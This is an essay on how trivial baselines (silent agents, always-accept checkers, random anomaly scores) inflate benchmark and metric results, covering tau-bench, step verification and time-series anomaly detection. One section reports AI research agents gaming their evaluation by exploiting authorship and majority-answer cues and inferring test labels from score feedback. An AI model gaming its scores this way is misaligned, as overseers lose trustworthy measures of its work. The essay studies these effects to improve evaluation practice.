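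Here, the label is the correct final state of the database. "Unchanged" is correct for 19 of the 50 airline tasks, while each task that needs a booking or a cancellation has its own correct state. A label can therefore dominate without being the majority. The "unchanged" tasks belong in the benchmark because a useful agent must be able to refuse, but the check cannot distinguish a reasoned refusal from no response.

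Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that prints the whole database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few more tasks require the answer to contain text that appears word for word in the database.

They compare the silent agent with one based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which passed 35% of the airline tasks. Zhu's slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* give the same 35% for a different model, o3-mini-high. Repeated trials make the comparison worse for real agents. One of the benchmark's measures, pass^k, counts a task only if the agent passes it in all k attempts. As k grows, the score of an agent with variable behaviour can only fall, while the silent agent's score stays at 38%.

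Some models scored far lower. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, GPT-4.1 has 16% and DeepSeek R1 has 10%. If the leaderboard uses the same 50 tasks and checks, R1 passed five of them, so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that require no change. Stronger agents usually score higher than an agent that does nothing. Eleven agents on the same site's page *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* score between 32.0% and 58.8%, and two of them are below the do-nothing score of 38%.

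Even a score of 58.8%, or about 29 of the 50 tasks, is hard to interpret. The agent may have passed all 19 tasks that require no change and only about a third of the other 31, or it may have failed nearly all of the 19 and passed up to 95% of the rest. Evaluators can resolve this by reporting a separate pass rate for each group. Averaging the two rates with equal weight would raise the silent agent's score from 38% to 50%, but this baseline would stay at 50% whatever the share of impossible requests.

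Most changes to the benchmark since 2024 address other problems. The Princeton site's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned subset of 26 airline tasks, which excludes those with wrong answer keys, contradictions of the policy, ambiguous instructions or dates in the past. These repairs help honest agents, but an agent that does nothing still has an advantage on tasks where the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

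The successor benchmark, described in *τ²-Bench* (2025), has more kinds of check, with separate ones for the database, what the agent told the customer, which actions it took, and whether plain-language statements hold for the conversation. The airline tasks use few of these. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), release v0.2.0 (October 2025) scores them by the database and the required text, and v1.0.0 (March 2026) keeps both checks. For retail tasks, v1.0.0 adds statements for a language model to judge, but only 40 of the 112 tasks with this kind of scoring contain any. Future AGI, a software vendor, reports in *tau bench explained* that a further version in 2026 includes more than 75 task fixes, but does not make clear whether any concern silence.

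The database and text checks still pass an empty run on any airline task that requires neither a database change nor particular text. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the graders and is instructed to make sure that an attempt that does nothing fails. For τ²-bench, these graders can read the messages as well as the database before and after the run. They need the messages for these airline tasks because only the conversation shows whether the agent refused.

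Checking for a refusal would fail an agent that says nothing, but a program that answers every request with "I'm sorry, our policy does not allow that" would still pass. If the agent also had to look up the ticket first, the program could add that step to its fixed routine. Always refusing stops scoring well only if other tasks contain nearly the same request and the agent should grant it.

Reporting the score of an agent that gives no response takes almost no effort, but it was rare in 2025. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks and credited only GAIA, a test for general assistants, with reporting the result of a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

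### Accepting every step, keeping every opinion

Checking reasoning is another task with a strong default, because most steps in a chain of reasoning are correct. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,032 steps from five kinds of problem, including multistep arithmetic and word sorting. A model receives the question, the reasoning so far and the current step, and classifies the step as correct or incorrect. It also receives between 128 and 1,024 labelled examples, of which 66% to 95% are labelled "correct", depending on the kind of problem and the number of examples.

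One of the five problems is tracking objects as they change places. Its test set has 462 steps, of which 104 are wrong, so a program that accepts every step is 77.5% accurate.

| | Accepts every step | Qwen3.5-27B with examples in the prompt | Mo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps rejected | 0 of 104 | 42 of 104 | 93 of 104 |
| Right steps accepted | 358 of 358 | 350 of 358 | 343 of 358 |
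| Accuracy | 77.5% | 84.8% | 94.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 69.1% | 92.6% |

The language model checks steps with nearly 85% accuracy but misses 60% of the errors. Mo and colleagues attribute such results to majority-label bias, a model's tendency to favour the most common label among its examples. Their method uses the language model only to represent each step as numbers, and a separate model predicts the verdict from these numbers and the examples. Across all five problems and four language models, this raises mean balanced accuracy from 59.9% to 74.4%. Both methods used the same examples, so the gain does not come from better data, though the method's developers made the comparison themselves.

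They also offer a useful test for base-rate effects, which is to shuffle the labels among the examples. This preserves how common each label is but breaks its connection to the items. On six other tasks, shuffling reduced accuracy from 80.7% to 50.1%, about the same as always giving the most frequent label (50.5%). The part of the score above 50% therefore depended on matching labels to items. To test for a cue such as question type, an evaluator could shuffle labels only within each type. A rule based on type alone would keep its score, while any accuracy that depended on other features of the items would be lost.

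Balancing the two verdicts stops a trivial strategy that always gives the same answer, but not one whose answer depends on the item. El, Paeng and colleagues' *Physics of Agents* (2026) provides an example. They simulated groups of language-model agents, usually 32 per group, that exchanged messages about a question for eight rounds. Each agent held one of two opinions, +1 or −1, in every round. They then built a mathematical model to predict each agent's next opinion from its current neighbours and its own leanings. Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that predicts no change is highly accurate.

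Suppose there are 1,000 such transitions, and 900 of them involve no change of opinion.

| Opinion now | Opinion next | Number | Copy the current opinion | Always predict +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 600 | 100% right | 100% right |
| −1 | −1 | 300 | 100% right | 0% right |
| −1 | +1 | 40 | 0% right | 100% right |
| +1 | −1 | 60 | 0% right | 0% right |
| Accuracy | | | 90% | 64% |
| Balanced accuracy | | | 88.5% | 50% |
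| Mean of the four groups | | | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary balanced accuracy lowers the constant answer's score to 50% but hardly affects the copying rule's. El and colleagues instead average the accuracy over all four groups, which gives a score of 50% to every rule that uses only the current opinion. If such a rule predicts +1 with probability a when the current opinion is +1, and with probability b when the current opinion is −1, its accuracies in the four groups, in the order of the table, are a, 1 − b, b and 1 − a. These add up to 2, so the mean is 0.5 for any a and b.

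The same argument works for any cue. If every combination of cue value and label occurs in the data, and an evaluator averages accuracy equally over those combinations, a rule that uses only the cue scores one divided by the number of labels. The rule that scored 90% on the photograph questions would have accuracies of 100%, 0%, 100% and 0% on the four combinations of question type and answer, for an average of 50%.

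On this measure, the best version of El and colleagues' model scores between 75% and 86% when it predicts one round ahead, while the copying rule scores exactly 50%. When the model has to predict all eight rounds from the starting opinions, it scores between 61% and 77%. The rule that repeats each agent's starting opinion scores between 53% and 65% on this task, probably because the four groups cancel out only the advantage of copying the previous round. The model's lead is therefore smaller than it would be against a 50% baseline, and in one comparison it is only four points (60.8% against 56.8%).

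Group averaging also changes how much each error counts. In the example, the 40 changes from −1 to +1 make up a quarter of the score, as do the 600 agents who stay at +1, so each change counts as much as 15 of those agents. A predictor that is right 80% of the time in every group beats copying by 30 points on this measure, although it makes twice as many errors. This weighting is reasonable for predicting when agents change their minds, but less reasonable for predicting what most agents will think in the next round.

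### Shortcuts found by automated researchers

In the cases so far, researchers knew which default to guard against. A 2026 experiment at Anthropic shows what can happen when they do not. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong language model using only labels from a weaker, error-prone model. The task stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

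The score for this task is the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on the true labels. On data about which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the agents reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of work. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods.

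Two more datasets contained solutions labelled correct or incorrect, one for maths problems and one for programming problems. On these, the agents found ways to predict the labels without using the weak teacher or the strong model's abilities.

The most frequent answer among the solutions to a maths problem is often correct. Suppose the dataset contains ten solutions to one problem, of which five end with the answer 42 and the other five each end with a different answer. A rule that labels the five matching solutions correct and the rest incorrect will often do well without checking any mathematics. The test was meant to measure how much a strong model can learn from a weak teacher, so the answer count was a surface cue here, even though counting answers is a sensible way to solve a maths problem with a group of solvers.

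For the programming problems, the researchers balanced correct and incorrect labels at every level of difficulty, so that a rule such as "hard problems have wrong solutions" would score 50%. They also collected solutions from several language models to avoid a bias toward any single model's style, but this made authorship available as a cue. The agents worked out how to group the solutions by the model that wrote them and which groups contained more correct solutions. If, at every level of difficulty, two models write equal numbers of solutions and 80% of one model's solutions are correct but only 20% of the other's, the labels are balanced by difficulty, but the cue-only accuracy for authorship is 80%.

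A standard safeguard against shortcuts is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data of a different kind from the training data. For maths, Wen and colleagues used problems from the AIME, an American competition, and for programming they used harder problems from the same collection. The shortcuts worked there too. The new problems differed in source or difficulty, but neither change stops the most frequent answer from being right or one model from being a better programmer than another. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the link between cue and label is different in the new data.

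None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts or the agents' other tricks, such as working out test labels from changes in the score. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. The researchers used only the chat data for the agents' main search because it was harder to exploit, and kept maths and programming to test whether the agents' ideas transferred. The best idea worked on both, while another worked on maths but failed on programming. The best idea's success on both is better evidence for it than its score of 0.97, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and see the test score each time.

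### Why optimisation finds these rules

The agents could adopt a trivial rule without knowing it was trivial, because they tried many ideas and kept those that raised the score, whether shortcuts or real methods. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed this behaviour only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

Ordinary training does the same thing in small steps. Suppose a classifier for the photograph questions starts by giving every item a 50% chance of "yes". Training adjusts the weight of each feature to reduce the log loss, a penalty for giving the true label a low probability. For a feature with two values, coded +1 and −1, the first adjustment is proportional to how often the feature agrees with the label minus how often it disagrees. This difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the question type and 0.6 − 0.4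 = 0.2 for a faint visual feature that indicates the right answer 60% of the time, so the weight of the question type grows four times as fast at first. Once the classifier relies on the question type, it gets 90% of the answers right, and anything it learns from the pictures can correct at most the remaining 10%.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, can push it toward a single verdict in a similar way. Suppose a model judges reasoning steps, 90% of which are correct, and earns a reward of 1 for each right verdict and 0 for each wrong one. If it says "correct" with probability p regardless of the step, its expected reward is

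0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

This increases with p up to p = 1, where the model accepts everything. As p rises, the model says "incorrect" less often, so it has fewer chances to learn when that verdict is right. In the simplest form of the method, the expected adjustment at each step is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. A model that has collapsed to one label therefore recovers slowly, even if someone corrects the reward. A training method that relies only on differences between several attempts at the same item teaches the model nothing once all the attempts give the same verdict.

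Giving every case the same label may even be the best policy under such a reward. If each correct label earns one point, the average reward equals accuracy, and the policy-violation detector from the first section is less accurate than a program that never flags anything. Training would therefore teach the detector to flag nothing, unless it first learned to flag more precisely.

This derivation shows which way the reward pushes, but not how often real training runs collapse. A model that already separates the two labels well can get more reward by using that ability than by always giving the same answer. Mo and colleagues found a related bias when the prompt contained examples, but their experiment did not change the models' weights, so it is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

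One correction is to give more reward for right verdicts on the rare label, with weights that balance the labels within each group. In the example, a ninefold reward for spotting an incorrect step makes the expected reward independent of p. Weights chosen for the whole dataset don't help with the photograph questions, because both labels are equally common overall, and the rule based on question type still earns 90% of the reward.

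### Balanced pairs

Researchers in visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures, faced this problem years earlier, because systems could guess many answers from the question alone. The second version of the VQA dataset, released in 2017, addressed this with balanced pairs, which are two similar pictures with different answers to the same question. For example, "Is the umbrella open?" would appear once with an open umbrella and once with a closed one.

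A rule that uses only the question must give the same answer to both halves of such a pair. If the question is yes-or-no, the rule gets one half right, so it scores 50% on a test made entirely of these pairs. This holds whether the rule uses the question's type, its length or a rare word, since both halves share all of these. Balancing by question type protects less, because it removes only the cue that someone chose to balance. If a system gets credit only when both answers are right, a question-only rule scores 0 and tossing a coin for each answer scores 25% on average.

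Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle to two benchmarks in which a grader picks the better of two responses. They present each pair in both orders and count the grader as correct only if it picks the better response both times. A grader that always prefers the first response scores 0, although it would score about 50% if each pair were shown once in random order. Reversing the order does not penalise a grader that prefers longer responses, because it picks the same response both times.

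On τ-bench, an evaluator could pair a request to cancel a non-refundable ticket with the same request for a refundable one. An agent that never responds, always refuses or always approves would pass at most one of the two tasks. To pass both, an agent would have to check the ticket and apply the policy.

Pairing examples prevents shortcuts only in the part that both halves share. When two pictures are paired with the same question, the question alone doesn't reveal the answer, but the pictures still might. If the pictures with closed umbrellas were mostly taken indoors, a system could answer from the background. An evaluator can pair pictures with similar backgrounds, but only after noticing that the background matters. In the programming data, Wen and colleagues thought to balance difficulty, but the agents used authorship instead.

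Balancing several known cues one at a time is not enough either. Suppose two models, A and B, each write equal numbers of solutions to easy and hard problems, with these shares correct:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Neither difficulty nor authorship predicts the label by itself, but a rule based on both of them scores 90%. Balancing the labels within every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Five levels of difficulty, eight authors and ten topics make 400 combinations, and each needs at least one correct and one incorrect solution, so the test needs at least 800 items. Some of these items may be impossible to find, such as a correct solution by the weakest author to the hardest problem, and leaving out the combinations that lack them makes the test less like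 the work it is supposed to represent.

An evaluator can search for unknown cues by training a classifier on only part of each item, such as the question without the picture or the style of the code without the problem. A score above chance shows that this part predicts the label, though someone still has to decide whether using it counts as doing the task. The automated researchers did a similar search by accident, and their findings would help anyone building the next version of the dataset. Wen and colleagues recommend testing new methods on entirely different datasets. That works as long as those datasets were built differently, since a new collection of maths problems with several sampled solutions each would probably have the same most-frequent-answer cue.

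## Long anomalies: when one hit is credited as many

Factories and data centres record measurements at regular intervals, producing time series. An anomaly detector scores each point in a time series by how abnormal it looks, then flags the points that score above a threshold. Faults usually last for a while, so the anomalous points form unbroken runs, an example of clustered truth. For years, most researchers evaluated these detectors with point adjustment, a rule that credits a detector with finding a whole run if it flags any point in it.

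The rule has three steps:

1. The detector flags points as usual.
2. The evaluator looks at each true run. If the detector flagged at least one of its points, the evaluator changes the record so that every point in the run counts as flagged. Everything outside the runs stays as it was.
3. The evaluator computes precision, recall and F1 from the changed record.

Xu and colleagues, who introduced the rule in 2018, reasoned that one alert during an incident is enough, because an operator who receives it will look at the data and find the rest. Ordinary F1 heavily penalizes a detector that raises only one alert, since flagging just the first minute of a 500-minute outage gives a recall of 0.002. But *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) points out that the anomalies in the 2018 paper were much shorter than those in some datasets to which other researchers later applied the rule.

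### What random flags score

Suppose a detector ignores the data and flags each point with probability q. It misses any given point with probability 1 − q, and all L points of a run with probability (1 − q)^L. The chance that it hits the run at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^L.

For q = 0.01 and L = 500, this is 0.993. In a series of 100,000 points with ten such runs, 5% of the points are anomalous. The detector flags about 1,000 points, 50 of them in the runs.

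| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 50 | 4,967 |
| False alarms | 950 | 950 |
| Misses | 4,950 | 33 |
| Precision | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

The recall of 0.99 is defensible because nearly all ten incidents set off an alert, but the precision of 0.84 hides the fact that 95% of the alerts were false. Sørbø and Ruocco fault the rule for multiplying the hits, but not the false alarms, before computing precision. F1 computed from the unadjusted precision and the adjusted recall would be 0.095, the same as for flagging every point.

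The damage depends on how long the runs are. The last column below gives the best expected score a random detector can reach by choosing how often to flag points, when 5% of the points are anomalous.

| Length of each run | Chance of a hit at q = 0.01 | Adjusted F1 at q = 0.01 | Best adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
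| 500 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Here, flagging a few points at random beats both constant strategies. Flagging everything scores 0.095 at any run length, and flagging nothing scores 0. Flagging at regular intervals does even better. Flagging every 500th point hits each run of 500 exactly once and raises only 190 false alarms, for an adjusted F1 of 0.98.

### The random detector that beat the published ones

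In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) showed how much this mattered on real benchmarks. They compared seven published detectors with random anomaly scores on five datasets, and also tested an untrained neural network with random weights. The SWaT and WADI datasets come from scaled-down water systems, SMD from 28 servers, and MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft.

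| Dataset | Best published detector, adjusted F1 | Random score, adjusted F1 | Best published detector, plain F1 | Untrained network, plain F1 | Random score, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.216 |
| WADI | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.570 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| MSL | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.217 | 0.236 | 0.190 |
| SMAP | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| SMD | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.529 | 0.466 | 0.080 |

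After adjustment, the random score beat all seven detectors on four of the five datasets. The exception was SMD, whose runs average 90 points, while those in the other datasets last hundreds or thousands. For runs this short, the formula predicts about the result that the random score got on SMD.

Without adjustment, the random score drops to the F1 of flagging every point, which is 0.190 on MSL, where 10.5% of the points are anomalous. It drops no lower because Kim and colleagues gave every method the threshold that scored best on the test labels. On the spacecraft data, several of the published detectors score barely above the F1 of flagging every point. On SMAP, for example, two of them score 0.227 and 0.228.

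The untrained network is a different kind of trivial strategy. Detectors of this type try to reproduce their input and treat a large error as a sign of an anomaly. An untrained network outputs values close to zero, so its error is about the size of the input. Since many anomalies in these datasets are spikes, it works as a cue-only baseline whose cue is the size of the readings. Kim and colleagues write that one detector, GDN, beat this kind of baseline on all five datasets, but their table shows it scoring lower on MSL, at 0.217 against 0.236. Some of the published detectors may also be better than their scores in the table, since Kim and colleagues had to rerun all of them to get plain F1 scores for MSL, SMAP and SMD.

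*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function* (Gim and Min, 2023) repeats the test on three of the datasets and reports lower adjusted scores for random flags: 0.907 on MSL, 0.618 on SMAP and 0.453 on SWaT. The choice of threshold probably explains the difference. Adjustment can never lower F1 at a fixed threshold, but in the paper's table one detector's F1 on SWaT drops from 0.739 to 0.548 after adjustment, so the adjusted and unadjusted scores must use different thresholds.

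In their results, Anomaly Transformer, a detector from 2022, has the highest adjusted F1 on all three datasets, between 0.882 and 0.943. Its plain F1 is 0.191, 0.227 and 0.217, the same to three decimals as the random score's.

### The replacement metrics

Researchers have proposed many replacements, and each tries to keep some tolerance for partial or slightly mistimed detections without rewarding luck.

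**PA%K**, proposed by Kim and colleagues, credits the detector with a whole anomalous run only if it flagged more than K% of that run. The score equals point-adjusted F1 at K = 0 and plain F1 at K = 100. Researchers can choose K or average the score over all values of K. On SWaT, that average was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for a random score.

Random flags at a 1% rate fail this test because they cover only about five points in a run of 500, but denser random flags can pass. With K = 20, a detector that flags 24% of all points at random exceeds the limit on nearly every run of 500 and scores about 0.30 on the example series, three times the score for flagging everything. It scores higher still when the base rate is 10% or more. In Gim and Min's results for K = 20, the random score reaches 0.475 on MSL, level with the best of three real detectors, and 0.496 on SMAP, where the best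 real detector scores 0.410.

PA%K also gives up the original rationale for point adjustment. In a small example by Gim and Min, a detector that raises an alert at the first moment of an incident and then stays silent scores 0.933 under point adjustment but only 0.222 under PA%K. They prefer to keep the adjustment and reduce the credit with each step of delay. This rewards prompt alerts, but at both decay rates they report, the random score ranked above all three real detectors on SMAP and SWaT.

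**The composite F-score** matches the operator's reasoning more closely. Its recall is the share of anomalous runs with at least one flag, and its precision is the share of flagged points that are anomalous, with no adjustment. Sørbø and Ruocco recommend it when one alert per incident is enough. Random flags and the timer both score about 0.095 on the example series. Counting precision in whole events as well would be a mistake, because a detector that flags every point would get perfect precision and recall from one long alarm that overlaps every run.

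The composite score still lets one well-covered run offset false alarms elsewhere. Suppose a detector finds one of the ten runs and flags all 500 of its points. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.1 and its score is 0.18. If it also flags every 500th point in the series, it touches the other nine runs and adds 190 false alarms. Precision falls only to 0.73, recall rises to 1, and the score rises to 0.84, even though the detector is no better at recognizing the other nine incidents.

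**Range-based F1** scores each true run and then averages over the runs. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, write the credit for one run as, in essence,

α × (1 if hit at all, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (share covered) × (penalty for fragments).

The evaluator chooses α and the penalty, and can also give more weight to the early part of a run. Precision is a similar average over the stretches the detector flagged, so a false alarm that lasts for 5,000 points lowers precision no more than a false alarm at a single point. When α is close to 1, flagging one point is again enough for nearly full recall on a run. Because there are so many settings, two papers can report a "range-based F1" and measure different things.

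**Affiliation F1** measures distance instead of overlap. It divides the timeline into zones, one around each true run, with borders halfway between neighbouring runs. For each flagged point, it computes the share of the zone that lies farther from the run than that point does, then averages these shares to get precision. Recall uses the same method with the distance from each true point to the nearest flag.

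A random flag is on average closer to the anomaly than about half of the points in its zone, so random flags get a precision of about 0.5. With many random flags, one is always near the anomaly and recall is close to 1, so F1 is about 0.67. Badly timed flags also score well when anomalies are rare. In a series of 30,000 points with one 101-point anomaly in the middle, a flag that misses the anomaly by four times the anomaly's length is still closer to it than 97% of all points.

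**Volume under the surface** (VUS) needs no threshold. It counts points just outside each true run as partly anomalous, so alerts slightly before or after the run get partial credit. It computes the area under the ROC curve (VUS-ROC) or the precision-recall curve (VUS-PR), repeats this for a range of margin widths, and averages the areas. The two versions differ on rare events in the same way as the ordinary areas under those curves.

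Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, checked 37 metrics against nine properties, such as scoring a detector higher if it finds one more anomaly, raises fewer false alarms or reacts earlier. None of the 37 has all nine properties, but two new metrics proposed in the paper do. Some of the failures reflect design choices. Wagner and colleagues assume that the labels are correct, so a false alarm is equally wrong wherever it falls between two anomalies. Affiliation F1 gives more credit to a false alarm closer to an anomaly because its designers assumed that labels are often slightly off.

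### Lyu's stress test

Until 2026, most of the evidence that the replacement metrics resist random scores came from the people who had proposed them. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, preprint, July 2026) tested them independently, mainly on the 250 series of the UCR Anomaly Archive, each of which has exactly one anomaly. The typical series has 30,000 points and an anomaly about 100 points long, for a base rate of 0.34%.

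Lyu ran six real detectors on every series and recorded the best score on each metric. Lyu then compared these with 41 score sequences made without knowing where the anomaly was: ten of independent random noise, ten random walks, ten with a single spike at a random place, ten with evenly spaced spikes, and one constant. Lyu called a metric gameable if, on at least 25% of the series, one of these sequences reached 90% of the best real detector's score.

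The test then varied how many attempts a dishonest or careless researcher makes before reporting only the best one.

| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 | Median score of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 0.68 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.60 |
| ROC AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.50 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | 0.02 |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% | 0.05 |
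| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.009 |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 0.009 |

None of the replacements for point adjustment could be gamed with a single attempt. When the best of 41 attempts was kept, affiliation F1 failed on nearly every series, compared with 76% for point adjustment itself. VUS-ROC failed on 131 series where VUS-PR did not, and the reverse never happened. Researchers often report the two side by side, as if they were equally strict.

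Lyu also tested how much bad timing each metric allows by shifting the true labels in time and scoring them as a detector's output. Under affiliation F1, labels shifted by four times the anomaly's length still reached 90% of the best real detector's score. Under the ROC measures, the labels could be shifted by twice the anomaly's length and still reach that level, and under the other metrics by half its length.

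### Why one long run acts like one positive item

When a detector's scores are independent noise, an anomaly of 101 points acts as 101 separate positive items, so the detector is unlikely to get a high ROC AUC by chance. The points' random ranks average out, and the AUC almost always falls between 0.4 and 0.6.

A random walk changes only a little from one point to the next, so all 101 anomalous points have nearly the same score and rank close together. The AUC is then roughly the share of clean points that rank below them, and it can be almost anything between 0 and 1. A single random event decides the rank of the whole group, so the test has, in effect, one positive item. Real detectors often produce smooth scores too, so their AUC on a series with one anomaly is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent points.

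If every rank is equally likely, a random walk has a 10% chance of an AUC above 0.9. The chance that at least one of ten random walks scores that high is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, close to the 60% that Lyu found for the best of 41. The same formula gives the chance of hitting a long run, with points in place of attempts. The other 31 challengers seem to have contributed little on the ROC measures, where Lyu names the random walk as the most effective. A pool of only random walks would pass the 25% line after about three attempts, while Lyu's mixed pool needed 9 to 11.

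A random walk needs far more luck to score well on the precision-recall area. The best real detector typically reached about 0.5, so a challenger needs about 0.45. To reach that, no more than about 50 clean points may outrank the 101 anomalous ones. In a series of 30,000 points, that is about 0.2% of the points, instead of 10%. The precision of a random score is limited to the base rate only on average, not in every case as Lyu writes. A random walk can therefore score well by chance on this measure too, but about sixty times less often.

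Extra attempts helped even less than this suggests. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success on every series, the best of 41 would succeed on 56% of the series under VUS-PR, but Lyu found that it succeeded on only 8%. The successes were concentrated on a few series where the real detectors scored only 0.04 to 0.17, so 90% of their score was easy to reach, and more attempts did little on the other series.

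Affiliation F1 can be exploited for a different reason. Random anomaly scores start with an F1 of 0.68, and a flag that happens to fall in the right part of the series raises it quickly. The anomaly scores don't need to be smooth, since independent noise is enough.

### How far the result carries

Lyu's paper is a single-author preprint that compares random scores with six detectors Lyu chose and ran. If those detectors were weak, the metrics would look easier to game than they are. This isn't a problem for affiliation F1 and the ROC measures, because the detectors scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the series where random scores matched them, so stronger detectors had little room to improve. For the precision-recall measures, the detectors were weak on exactly the series where random scores beat them, so those metrics are probably harder to game than the table shows.

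Lyu also cropped every series longer than 40,000 points to a window of that length around the anomaly. The longest had 900,000 points, so cropping can make the anomaly's share of the series more than 20 times as large. That makes high precision easier to reach by chance, which again puts the precision-recall measures at a disadvantage.

On other benchmarks the sizes changed considerably. The table gives the share of series on which the best of 41 attempts succeeded.

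| Metric | UCR | SMAP | SMD | MSL | NAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 98% | 85% | 7% | 77% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 60% | 42% | 0% | 41% | 62% |
| VUS-PR | 8% | 5% | 4% | 9% | 25% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 7% | 10% | 7% | 14% | 29% |
| Range-based F1 | 6% | 15% | 0% | 23% | 35% |

Lyu attributes the low figures for SMD to the strength of the real detectors there. On NAB, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, even VUS-PR reached the 25% line. NAB's labels may be part of the reason. Sørbø and Ruocco report that its makers placed a wide window around the start of each anomaly, so that 10% of the data was labelled anomalous, and that at least half of those points had looked normal to the people who labelled them. A real detector that does not flag the normal-looking points loses recall, which lowers the score a random guess has to beat, and a base rate of 10% makes a random guess more likely to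 hit a labelled point. The secondary benchmarks are also small, with 22 to 52 series each.

Lyu picked the best of 41 attempts separately for each series, whereas a researcher who runs a detector with 41 random seeds usually reports the one with the best average over the whole benchmark. Averaging removes most of the luck. For random walks on 250 series, the average ROC AUC would vary by only about 0.02 from seed to seed, and the best of 41 averages would be about 0.54. Picking the best seed is still bad practice. It could make a random detector look good on a benchmark with a handful of series, but not on one with 250.

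Choosing the best threshold within each series is nonetheless common. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports affiliation F1 at the best of 1,500 thresholds, using the test labels to choose one for each series and each metric. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) likewise uses the best attainable value of each metric that needs a threshold, under one of its two protocols.

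The 1,500 thresholds all apply to one score sequence, so a lucky result is much less likely than with 1,500 separate attempts, but a random score can still benefit when some of its flags happen to fall in the right places. Fixing the number of flags in advance only partly solves the problem. When Lyu did this, the best of 41 attempts still succeeded on 66% of the UCR series under affiliation F1.

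Practice has moved in the direction these results support. *RATFM* (2025) leaves out point-adjusted F1 because it often produces unrealistically high recall, and both of the 2026 papers report VUS-PR, which needs no threshold. Researchers still disagree about the two versions of VUS, VUS-ROC and VUS-PR. *VUS* (2025) ranks VUS-ROC first among the measures it compares for stability under changes in delay, noise and the ratio of normal to abnormal points. Lyu tests whether a detector with no skill can reach a high score, and a metric can be very stable and still fail that test.

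An evaluator can check whether a detector beats chance on a particular benchmark by giving a random walk the same number of attempts and the same choice of thresholds, then reporting the two scores side by side. On the UCR series, the median best score under affiliation F1 is 1.00 for the real detectors and 0.98 for the 41 challengers. Under VUS-PR, the medians are 0.47 and 0.03.

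## Events concentrated at predictable times and places

A random walk matches an anomaly only by chance, but a guess that always names the same position will often be right if the true events tend to occur there. Suppose the task is to name which fifth of a video contains an event, and 40% of the events occur in the first fifth. A program that always answers "the first fifth" is right 40% of the time, compared with 20% if the events were evenly spread.

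In general, a fixed guess scores the share of true events that fall inside its window:

score = Σ P(x), summed over the positions x in the window,

where P(x) is the share of events at position x. The best fixed guess is the window, of whatever size the test allows, that contains the most events. A system that is right 55% of the time on the video test has a skill of (0.55 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.44 if the reference is a randomly chosen fifth. If the reference is the best fixed guess, its skill is only (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.25. The Dutch Draw baseline misses this difference because it averages over every order of the items.

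The window can also be timed from an earlier event instead of the start of the recording, for example the three weeks after an earthquake.

### Alarms after every large earthquake

Large earthquakes almost always have aftershocks, and a forecaster can exploit this by raising an alarm after every large earthquake. In 1996 the seismologist Yan Kagan used such automatic alarms to judge the VAN predictions, a disputed series of forecasts for Greece based on electrical signals. The statistician Philip Stark proposed tossing a biased coin after each large earthquake and raising an alarm only on heads, so that the coin's bias controls the number of alarms.

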